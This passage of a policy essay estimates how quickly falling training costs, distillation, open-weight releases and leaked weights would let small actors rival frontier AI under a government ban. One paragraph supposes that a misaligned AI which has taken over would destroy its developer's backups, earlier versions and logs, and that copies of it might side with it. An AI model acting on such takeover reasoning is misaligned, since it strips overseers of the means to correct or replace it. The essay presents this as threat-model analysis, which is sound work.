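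The experiments leave out post-training, which has produced much of the recent improvement in language models. Forethought expects reasoning training to depend on scale too. The usual method rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so a model that almost never reaches one has almost nothing to learn from, and small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level. The notes call the question deeply uncertain, however, because nobody has measured post-training gains against compute as Gundlach's team did for pre-training. A small project can also start post-training from someone else's published model, in which case the scale of its own run matters less.

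### Better data can help small runs more

Ho thinks the best argument that data has mattered more than algorithms comes from Beren Millidge, another AI researcher. Developers have replaced raw web pages with text that they filter, arrange and often generate for training, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

The most direct test is an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which covered models from 2019 to 2025. For each year, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from a nonprofit institute. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a separate program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han trained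 models on combinations of recipe and text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for the same score by 12×, and six years of better recipes cut it by 3.7×. Together, the newest data and recipe cut it by only about 15× compared with the oldest pairing (1.57× a year). As in the MIT experiments, this was well below the product of the separate savings, here 44×.

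Patel and Han suspect that the data gains shrink as models grow. A small network has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters more, whereas a large one can pick out what is useful from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. Forethought's notes cite a paper with the same result, in which filtering helped when compute was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. In terms of f(C), this kind of improvement gets smaller as C grows. Small projects can benefit from it because anyone can download the public collections, which weakens the claim that progress always favours the largest developers.

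Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from one archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and nobody can keep finding better subsets of one archive forever. They did not test text written by other AI models or by paid experts. Small projects lack the money for expert text, but training on text from a stronger model is a form of distillation, which gives them some of the benefit of a large training run they did not pay for.

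### What hobbyists have done with GPT-2

Amateurs have been testing algorithmic improvements in public through the *nanoGPT speedrun*, in which anyone can try to train a network of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on web text in the shortest time on eight H100s. The race began in 2024 with code from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, collaborators had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025, and it stayed near there until July.

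In May 2026, three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds for a class project. Their write-up, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), describes dozens of failed experiments behind an improvement of 0.6 seconds. The fastest time since then appears to be 77.34 seconds, which Wang (2026) credited in June to Recursive, a company using AI to do AI research.

That is a 35-fold speed-up over two years, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that small projects gain slowly than it seems, because progress slowed sharply. The first 15× took only eight months, and the next 2.3× took about seventeen, a rate of roughly 1.8× a year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where each idea came from. Of a total speed-up of 31×, techniques taken directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7×, adapted ones 3.0×, and ideas the speedrunners invented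 1.6×. Most of the early speed-up came from bringing simple code up to the standard of published research.

The later gains are not very expensive. In a July analysis, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction in training time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the time again would cost about $170,000, though the price is unlikely to hold as the easier ideas run out. Some of the ideas also work at large scale. The speedrun's most important invention, an optimizer called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

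Some speedrun records came from algorithms that need fewer FLOP, and others from software that uses the same chips more fully, such as a new version of a programming library. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI coding tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that FLOP fell roughly in proportion to training time and that other savings were fairly minor. He estimated progress at about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed.

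The split looks different over the longer period since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach separately found yearly FLOP savings of about 1.6× to 1.7×. Whitfill estimated a total speed-up of 707× on identical hardware. Seven years at 1.65× gives only about 33×, so the remaining factor of 20 or so would have come from making better use of the chips. Gundlach's estimate of the total fall in cost was much lower, about 75×.

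Karpathy's later project, *nanochat*, aims to match the full-sized GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in a week for about $43,000. Karpathy said, in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours for about $73. That is 600 times cheaper over seven years, or 2.5× a year. In March 2026, switching to a newer Nvidia dataset cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 on the same chips. *Train your own ChatGPT*, a guide from the software company Apidog, gives a more recent record of 1.65 hours for $48.

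Byrnes roughly split the 600× into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from making better use of a given machine, and 8× from better data. The algorithms and data together give 40×, or about 1.7× a year. He wrote the essay quickly, described himself as far from an expert and had never trained a language model, so the split is an informed guess. It is consistent with the Patel and Han experiment, where data also mattered more than recipes.

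Byrnes claims more broadly that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have produced less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also doubts that new efficiency makes up much of the 4× a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested for the industry. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may call that a 1.5× gain, but a group with eight chips never had the problem and gets nothing from the solution. Savings of this kind are also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its maximum speed.

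The estimates of yearly gains from small runs are surprisingly close, at 1.5× at most in the MIT experiments, 1.57× for Patel and Han, about 1.6× in the speedrun and 1.7× in Byrnes's split. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because Gundlach contributed to two of them and Byrnes relied heavily on his work. Some of the figures also include gains from better data, while others don't. At 1.6× a year, the compute requirement halves about every 18 months, more than twice as long as it takes at 3×.

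All of these runs are tiny, though. Even nanochat's 3.04-hour run used less than 10^20 FLOP. A suppressor would worry long before a dangerous capability needed so little compute, since a single H100 can perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The closest thing to an estimate for runs of intermediate size is the MIT reconstruction at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gives an efficiency gain of 2.1× a year. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take about 12 years to need only 10^22, compared with a little over 8 years at 3× and 4 years at 10×.

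The twelve-year estimate could be too long, because the fall begins at large scale, where scale-dependent gains are biggest, and because the 2.1× leaves out post-training. It could also be too short, because most of the 2.1× came from two changes that the field can make only once. Forethought concludes in its notes that a fixed cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than a steady 3× a year implies, and that this weakens the case for also banning algorithmic research.

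## Repeating a capability compared with reaching it first

Most of the measured rates describe *catch-up progress*, in which developers use less training compute to reach a score that another developer has already reached. *Frontier progress*, the gain from better algorithms in reaching a capability that no model has reached yet, seems to be slower. Estimates that follow the models trained with the least compute at each capability level, such as Scher's, came out higher than those that follow the leading models' recipes. The ranges overlap too much to show how big the difference is, but there are good reasons to expect one. The difference matters to a suppressor because a hidden project might have no more advanced developer to catch up with.

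### What a follower gets for free

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142 on it with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Three months later, a revised version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored the same with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, and the uncertainty interval around each score is roughly ten points wide.

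Part of the saving comes from knowing that something is possible. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time many people thought unbeatable until someone beat it. His example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months they had built a program that scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Ho estimates that the team used about half the compute.

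Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the compute that Epoch guesses went into o1. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

A leader also has to choose the size of a training run before knowing how much compute the new capability needs, so it may well overshoot, while a follower can aim at a known target.

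Still, Ho doubts that copied ideas could make up for having a tenth of the compute. The leaders copy from the followers too, particularly when the followers publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than Anthropic or OpenAI, still use much more of it for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if they could learn the full training recipe from someone else's model. A hidden project would therefore need more compute than the final training run of its model uses.

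### How distillation works

Followers can also learn directly from the leading model through *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher.

The developer starts by feeding a large amount of text to the teacher. At each position in the text, the teacher calculates a probability for every token that might come next, and the developer stores these probabilities. The student then reads the same text and makes its own predictions, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters to bring them closer to the teacher's. In ordinary training, the penalty at each position is −ln p_S(w), where p_S(w) is the probability that the student gave to the token w that really came next. With a teacher, the penalty becomes:

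loss = −Σ p_T(w) × ln p_S(w)

Here p_T(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a" and the original text continues with "cup". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "cup". The teacher might give 60% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and almost nothing to "bicycle", so a student trained on these probabilities learns something about every word from a single position. It therefore needs less text, and so less compute, to reach the same level.

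Distillation in the original sense requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Someone using a closed model usually sees only the text it writes and has to train the student on that. Most people in the field now call both methods distillation.

An early success was DistilBERT, released in 2019 by the AI company Hugging Face, which trained it to imitate Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept about 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tests, and training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

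A recent example is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions. According to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), the teacher model has 8 billion parameters and took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. The developers then trained students of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The largest student took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifteenth of the teacher's training compute. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without such a teacher, took 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the teacher took relatively little compute because all the students could use the same stored probabilities. The developers claim that the students compete with other models of their size, which is a weaker claim than matching the teacher.

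A model can also learn a lot from written text alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on reasoning written by cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training it on questions and final answers, without the reasoning, raised its score to only 3.4%. The low starting score suggests the model wasn't working through the problems step by step, so part of what it learned may have been a habit rather than a new ability. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training on the reasoning brought the model to between 12% and 16%, only slightly more than the 11% it reached with questions and answers alone.

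The size of the student also matters. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, totaling around 4 billion tokens. The table shows their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
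| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score, while on AIME it loses nearly two thirds of it. Distillation appears to save several powers of ten in compute when judged by MATH alone, but a factor of several when judged by GPQA.

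Ho thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold when the student has to keep a broad range of abilities, and far more when it needs only a narrow one. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. He also expects that developers who want strong reasoning will still have to let the student learn from its own trial and error, which takes more compute. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't quite close it. He calls the evidence patchy, and some of it is in terms of training text or model size, which convert only loosely into FLOP.

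### Who paid for the teacher

Estimates of training compute usually cover only the run that produced the model. When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the student's developer reports the compute it used itself, but someone else may have trained the teacher. If the teacher is a closed model, the student's developer probably doesn't know how much compute went into it. Text written by AI models is also common on the web, so a developer may train on another model's outputs without intending to.

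Leaving out the teacher's compute is reasonable for a developer who already has a teacher, since the extra compute needed is small, but it is misleading for one who doesn't. The largest Apertus student took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed could do in about eight months. Adding the teacher brings the total to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or more than twelve years on the same chip.

Some published comparisons leave out even more. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares 1.2 million GPU-hours for training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch with about 622 for a distilled version. Even on H100s at full speed, 622 GPU-hours is 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a ninth of what the Apertus student needed, although that model was half the size. The distillation run almost certainly started from a pre-trained student, in which case the 622 GPU-hours leave out two large earlier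 runs, the student's pre-training and the teacher's training.

This affects the catch-up rates too. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for some capability threefold in a year, and that having a teacher cuts it by another factor of five. A follower one year behind the leader then needs a fifteenth of the leader's compute, and a trend line through the two models falls 15× a year. But the reduction from having a teacher doesn't compound. Next year's follower gets another threefold saving from algorithms, while the factor from having a teacher stays at about five, which is worth about a year and a half of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Extending the 15× line for a decade therefore applies the factor of five ten times, when it should be applied only once.

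### Cheaper copies and new abilities

A student mostly does what its teacher could already do, at lower cost. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes this from doing something new, using a model of AI systems that help with AI research. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research a given amount of computing power for inference produces on those tasks. Greater efficiency therefore works like having more automated researchers.

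His main argument is that neither can replace the other. Older models of research add up everyone's effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He assumes that research needs many different tasks and that doing more of one makes up only partly for doing too little of another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most research that L human researchers can produce with unlimited AI help is:

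L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The constant σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times what the humans could do alone, however cheap the AI becomes. If it can do 90% of them, the ceiling is about 370 times.

The result depends on σ and on the assumption that humans do all the remaining tasks, but it matters for suppression. A hidden project with an old model can use better algorithms to run more copies of it, which helps until the tasks the model can't do become the bottleneck. Getting past that point takes a more capable model, and the measured fall in compute for existing capabilities is weak evidence of how hard that model would be to build.

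### If the ban comes before any dangerous model

If governments closed the large laboratories before anyone had trained a dangerous model, a hidden project would have no teacher model for the dangerous capability, no published method for reaching it, and no assurance that its own approach would work. It would have to do frontier research on a small project's hardware. Rates such as Scher's 57× a year would greatly overstate its prospects. The 2× to 3× a year from better algorithms alone would be a better guide, if research continued at all.

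The project would still have the open-weight models from before the ban, though, and could use them as teachers, as starting points for further training, or as programming assistants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher, but that it can spread capabilities, even from closed models. So the old models could bring a small project close to their own level, but it would have to make any further progress on its own.

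How much the ban achieves therefore depends on when it comes. If the leading models are still far from dangerous, the project has a long way to go, with no more advanced developer to follow. If they are only a few months away, further training on a stored model might be enough. An early ban also stops the "slipstream effect" described in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), in which ever larger frontier models help to automate AI research and so reduce the compute that everyone else needs to reach a dangerous capability.

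A misaligned AI that has taken over cannot be in this position, because it is a dangerous model that someone trained. Its developer may have had backups of its weights, earlier versions, smaller students, or logs of its answers to users. The AI would presumably destroy these first, and it would know better than anyone where to look. An exact copy might share its goals and side with it. An earlier version or a retrained one would be harder to predict.

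### How soon the weights become public

So far, developers of open-weight models have matched the best closed models within months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open model. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of about three months.

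The real lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and the index omits models that outsiders can't test.

For anyone trying to suppress AI development, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a separate report that month, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

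The lag is an average over an uneven process. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes cycles in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead and others then reverse-engineer, replicate and distill what it did. The lag also depends on a few companies choosing to publish. Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of keeping their best models closed, and a government could forbid publication much more easily than it could police private computers. But nobody can recall weights that are already public. If a closed laboratory trained a dangerous model and the pattern of 2026 held, a suppressor would have roughly four to seven months before anyone could download something similar.

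### What it takes to run a model

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would take one H100 127 years at full speed. Finishing in three months would take about 500 H100s, and in practice more, because chips rarely run at full speed for long. Once R1 is trained, generating a token takes about two operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The compute used for training could generate about 54 trillion tokens.

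The obstacle to running a large model is usually memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the chips need quick access to all of them, even though only a small fraction are active at a time. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter in about four bits instead of sixteen, with some loss of quality. At the 0.54 bytes per parameter that Epoch AI uses for such models, R1's weights take up about 360 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has more than enough. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a price of $25,000 or more per chip, so the eight chips would cost at least $200,000, which a university department or small company could afford.

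In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then sold for under $2,500, could run a model with about 40 billion parameters. Epoch counted about 30 gigabytes of usable memory on the card, with about 7 going to the model's working record of the conversation, 2 to other software, and the rest to the parameters. The best open models of that size matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, with an average lag of 7.4 months on GPQA, 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

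Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its calculation also assumes a short conversation. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering needs about 15 gigabytes for its working record, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Epoch doesn't seem to have repeated the analysis since. The nearest thing to an update is *The Desktop Frontier*, in which one practitioner, Osman (2026), predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run something as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, in roughly 18 months. His forecast is a guess about future compression and distillation and could easily be wrong.

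### If dangerous weights get out

If a dangerous model leaked, the suppressor would therefore have to find every copy of it and any machine that could run it, as well as prevent training runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for months. R1's compressed weights would fit on an ordinary external drive. The 4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used to teach R1's students would take up about 16 gigabytes, assuming four characters to a token, and would fit on a memory stick. A limit on training compute would not stop people from copying either of them.

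In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about a week. Those models were nowhere near dangerous in the sense that matters here, and laboratories now guard their best models more carefully. But a suppressor that starts work after such a leak can't undo it and won't know how many copies exist.

The holder of a leaked model could also adapt it to weaker hardware by training a smaller model on its outputs. This would take a small fraction of the compute used to train the original, and the smaller model might fit on a gaming card. Judging by the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, it would lose some ability on harder tests, and a very small one would lose most of it. A narrow dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software, would probably survive better than one that depends on broad competence over long tasks.

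Someone who has the weights is still not the equal of a dominant AI that controls most of the world's remaining chips. In Tadepalli's terms, the two could have the same capability but hugely different amounts of automated labour. A government enforcing a ban lacks this advantage unless it uses dangerous AI itself, so a leak is probably worse for a government than for a misaligned AI that has already taken over.

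## How many owners would have enough hardware

If no dangerous weights leak, anyone who wants a rival model has to train one, and only people with enough chips can do that. As training requires less computing, their number will grow at a rate that depends on how much computing each kind of owner has.

### From FLOP to machines

The round figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 comes from the chip's rating under American export rules, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800. At 16 bits per operation, that is about 988 trillion operations per second.

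No chip keeps this up during training, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of its peak speed that it achieves is called *utilisation*. At 40% utilisation, a server with eight H100s performs this much in a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

A fast gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, peaks at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, a twelfth of the H100's speed. Running all year at 40% of its peak, it performs about 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the server's total.

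These figures could be off by a factor of about two. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), assumes 30% utilisation for a large data centre, but also training with 8-bit numbers, which lets an H100 do about twice as many operations. Together, these assumptions would raise the server's total by 50%.

### Years until a small project has enough

The waiting time follows from setting the falling requirement equal to what a project can perform in a year:

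t = ln(C0 / C1) / ln g

C0 is the training compute the capability needs at first, C1 is the project's total compute per year, and g is the yearly efficiency gain. Suppose the first dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, a little more than the largest runs of 2025 are thought to have used. That would occupy about 79,000 H100s for a year, or 320,000 for three months. For the eight-chip server, C0 / C1 is 10^4, so if efficiency doubles every year, the wait is ln(10^4) / ln(2), or about 13 years.

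The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows how much compute the first dangerous model will take.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until one server-year is enough (10^23 FLOP) | Years until one gaming-card-year is enough (10^21 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 23 | 34 |
| 2× | 13 | 20 |
| 3× | 8 | 13 |
| 10× | 4 | 6 |
| 20× | 3 | 5 |

The evidence for rates of 10× and 20× comes from large models that matched what other models could already do, mostly over a year or two. Nobody has measured such rates at 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP. For very small runs, the estimates cluster around 1.5× a year, and the one reconstruction at about 10^22 FLOP gave 2.1×.

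A rate that slows as the training run shrinks is therefore more plausible than any single row of the table. If the requirement fell 3× a year down to 10^25 FLOP, 2× a year from there to 10^23, and 1.5× a year below that, a server would be enough after about 11 years and a gaming card after about 22. The points where the rate changes are invented, but a slowing rate fits the measurements better than a constant 3×.

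Errors in the starting figure matter most when progress is slow. If the first dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP, the wait grows by about six years when efficiency improves 1.5× a year, but by one year at 10×. A one-time fivefold saving from using a teacher model shortens the wait by four years at 1.5× and by a year and a half at 3×.

Owners of small machines can't gain much by training for longer. A three-year run can begin when the compute requirement is three times higher than a one-year run on the same hardware could meet. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the longer run can start only one year sooner, so it finishes a year later. At 1.5× a year, it can start 2.7 years sooner and finishes about eight months earlier. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the earliest finish comes from a run that lasts 1 / ln g years. That is about eleven months at 3× a year and two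 and a half years at 1.5×, where it finishes only about nine months before a one-year run would.

### Who owns how much

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100s' worth was running, since chips take months to install. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit operations. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, though Epoch considers it most accurate for training.

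Five American developers have the most compute. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's total anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, and Meta's is also unclear. Together the five had less than half of the world's cumulative total. Epoch's survey doesn't yet cover the leading Chinese laboratories, which build competitive models with less compute.

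The rest of the chips belong to many companies, universities and governments that nobody seems to have counted, but the total number of chips limits how many owners there could be. If 16 million H100-equivalents are running, they can make up at most 1,600 clusters of 10,000 or 2 million servers of eight. The real number of owners must be far lower, because ownership is so concentrated. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth.

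Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's survey, gives a narrower count. It tracks clusters containing 460,904 chips of the H100's generation, enough for about 46 clusters of 10,000 chips, 4,600 clusters of 100, or 57,600 single servers. The survey misses many systems, and this figure leaves out newer chips, so the number of owners of larger clusters probably lies between these totals and the ceilings. The number for smaller clusters is harder to estimate.

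| Size of project | Hardware | FLOP in a year | Ceiling on owners | Guess at owners | Years until enough, at 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.3 × 10^28 | 16 | five to ten | 0 |
| National or cloud cluster | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1,600 | hundreds | 3 |
| University or startup | 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 160,000 | thousands | 10 |
| Single server | 8 | 10^23 | 2 million | tens of thousands or more | 13 |
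| Home computer | one gaming card | 10^21 | not in this count | millions | 20 |

These guesses are accurate to within a factor of ten at best. There doesn't seem to be a public count of home computers with a fast enough graphics card, and "millions" is based only on how widely such cards sell.

Many more groups could carry out a run at the cluster scale than own a cluster, because they can rent one. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and a startup that owns no chips can rent a cluster for a few months.

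*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews existing legal thresholds, which fall near the top of this range. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about what 800 H100s could perform in a year. An American order, since revoked, made cloud companies report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks. A cluster of that speed could perform the assumed 10^27 FLOP run in a little under ten months. If the compute needed for that run then fell 3× a year, it would drop below the European threshold after about four years.

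The step from servers to home computers adds the most people, because it expands the possible rivals from organisations and a few wealthy individuals to a large part of the general public. If algorithmic efficiency improved 2× a year, the hardware requirement would take almost seven years to fall from the server level to the home-computer level. At 1.5× a year, it would take more than eleven.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

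Memory is the hardest limit on a single card. During training, the card must store each parameter, the correction calculated for it, and two running averages kept by the usual optimizer, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A card with 24 gigabytes can therefore train a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and fewer once it also stores intermediate results.

That is less than the card's speed would justify. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the Chinchilla work suggests about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of C FLOP therefore suits a model of N parameters where

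C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

For 10^21 FLOP, N is about 2.9 billion parameters, which need about 46 gigabytes, so memory limits the gaming card before time does. For the server's 10^23 FLOP, N is about 29 billion, which needs about 460 gigabytes and fits in the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s. Owners can reduce the GPU memory needed by storing numbers in fewer bits or moving some of them to the computer's main memory, though moving them slows the run. A model with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters would need about 130 H100s for memory alone, however long the run lasted.

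Enough ordinary text is publicly available to train models of these sizes. The 29-billion-parameter model would need about 580 billion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, has 1.3 trillion. However, a dangerous capability may depend on unpublished material, such as experts' worked solutions or the practice tasks that laboratories build for post-training.

The table also assumes that the project knows what to run and spends all of its year's computing on it. Even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, experiments take more compute than the final runs. If a project needed three FLOP of experiments for every FLOP of final training, it could put only a quarter of its budget into the final run and would have to wait another 3.4 years at 1.5× a year, or 1.3 years at 3×. It would also need people who can tell a promising experiment from a useless one, and server counts don't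 measure how many such people there are.

Breakdowns hurt small projects less than large ones. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model of 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures cited by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Most came from faulty chips or memory. That is about one interruption per chip every six years, so a server with eight chips would have one or two a year. A bad training recipe is a more serious risk. A large laboratory can stop a run that is going badly and start again, whereas someone with one server may discover only after months that the year's computing has been wasted.

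Better chips would shorten the wait for a small project. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for someone who can keep buying new hardware, the formula's g becomes 1.3 times larger. At an algorithmic gain of 1.5× a year, the wait falls from 23 years to 14 for a server-sized budget and from 34 to 21 for a gaming-card-sized budget. At 3× a year, the wait for the server-sized budget falls only from 8.4 years to 6.8. If a suppressor shut the chip factories, hardware would stop improving and the table's figures, which assume fixed hardware, would apply.

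### Pooling machines over the internet

People who each own too little hardware could combine their machines. *Distributed training* is training one model on chips in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two versions, one in which large companies may link several of their own data centres and another in which communities may pool their hardware over the internet. The company version does not increase the number of owners with enough hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which only the richest developers could attempt.

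Distance is a problem because chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange data. Each chip processes some of the text and calculates how the parameters should change, and then all the chips combine their changes before continuing. Inside a data centre, this happens many times a minute over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over such connections would take about 5,000 years, because the run needs some 235,000 exchanges and each would take about eight days.

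One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps. The participants then average their changes and all resume from the resulting model. The researchers found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

The loss grows with the number of participants, because copies that train apart drift in different directions, and averaging them discards some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central weakness. In experiments that Epoch AI reviewed, going from one participant to eight had about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. Epoch extrapolated to 10,000 participants by assuming that each eightfold increase multiplies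 the compute needed by another 1.5, and estimated that such a run would need six times the FLOP of an ordinary one. Nobody has tested this at close to that size.

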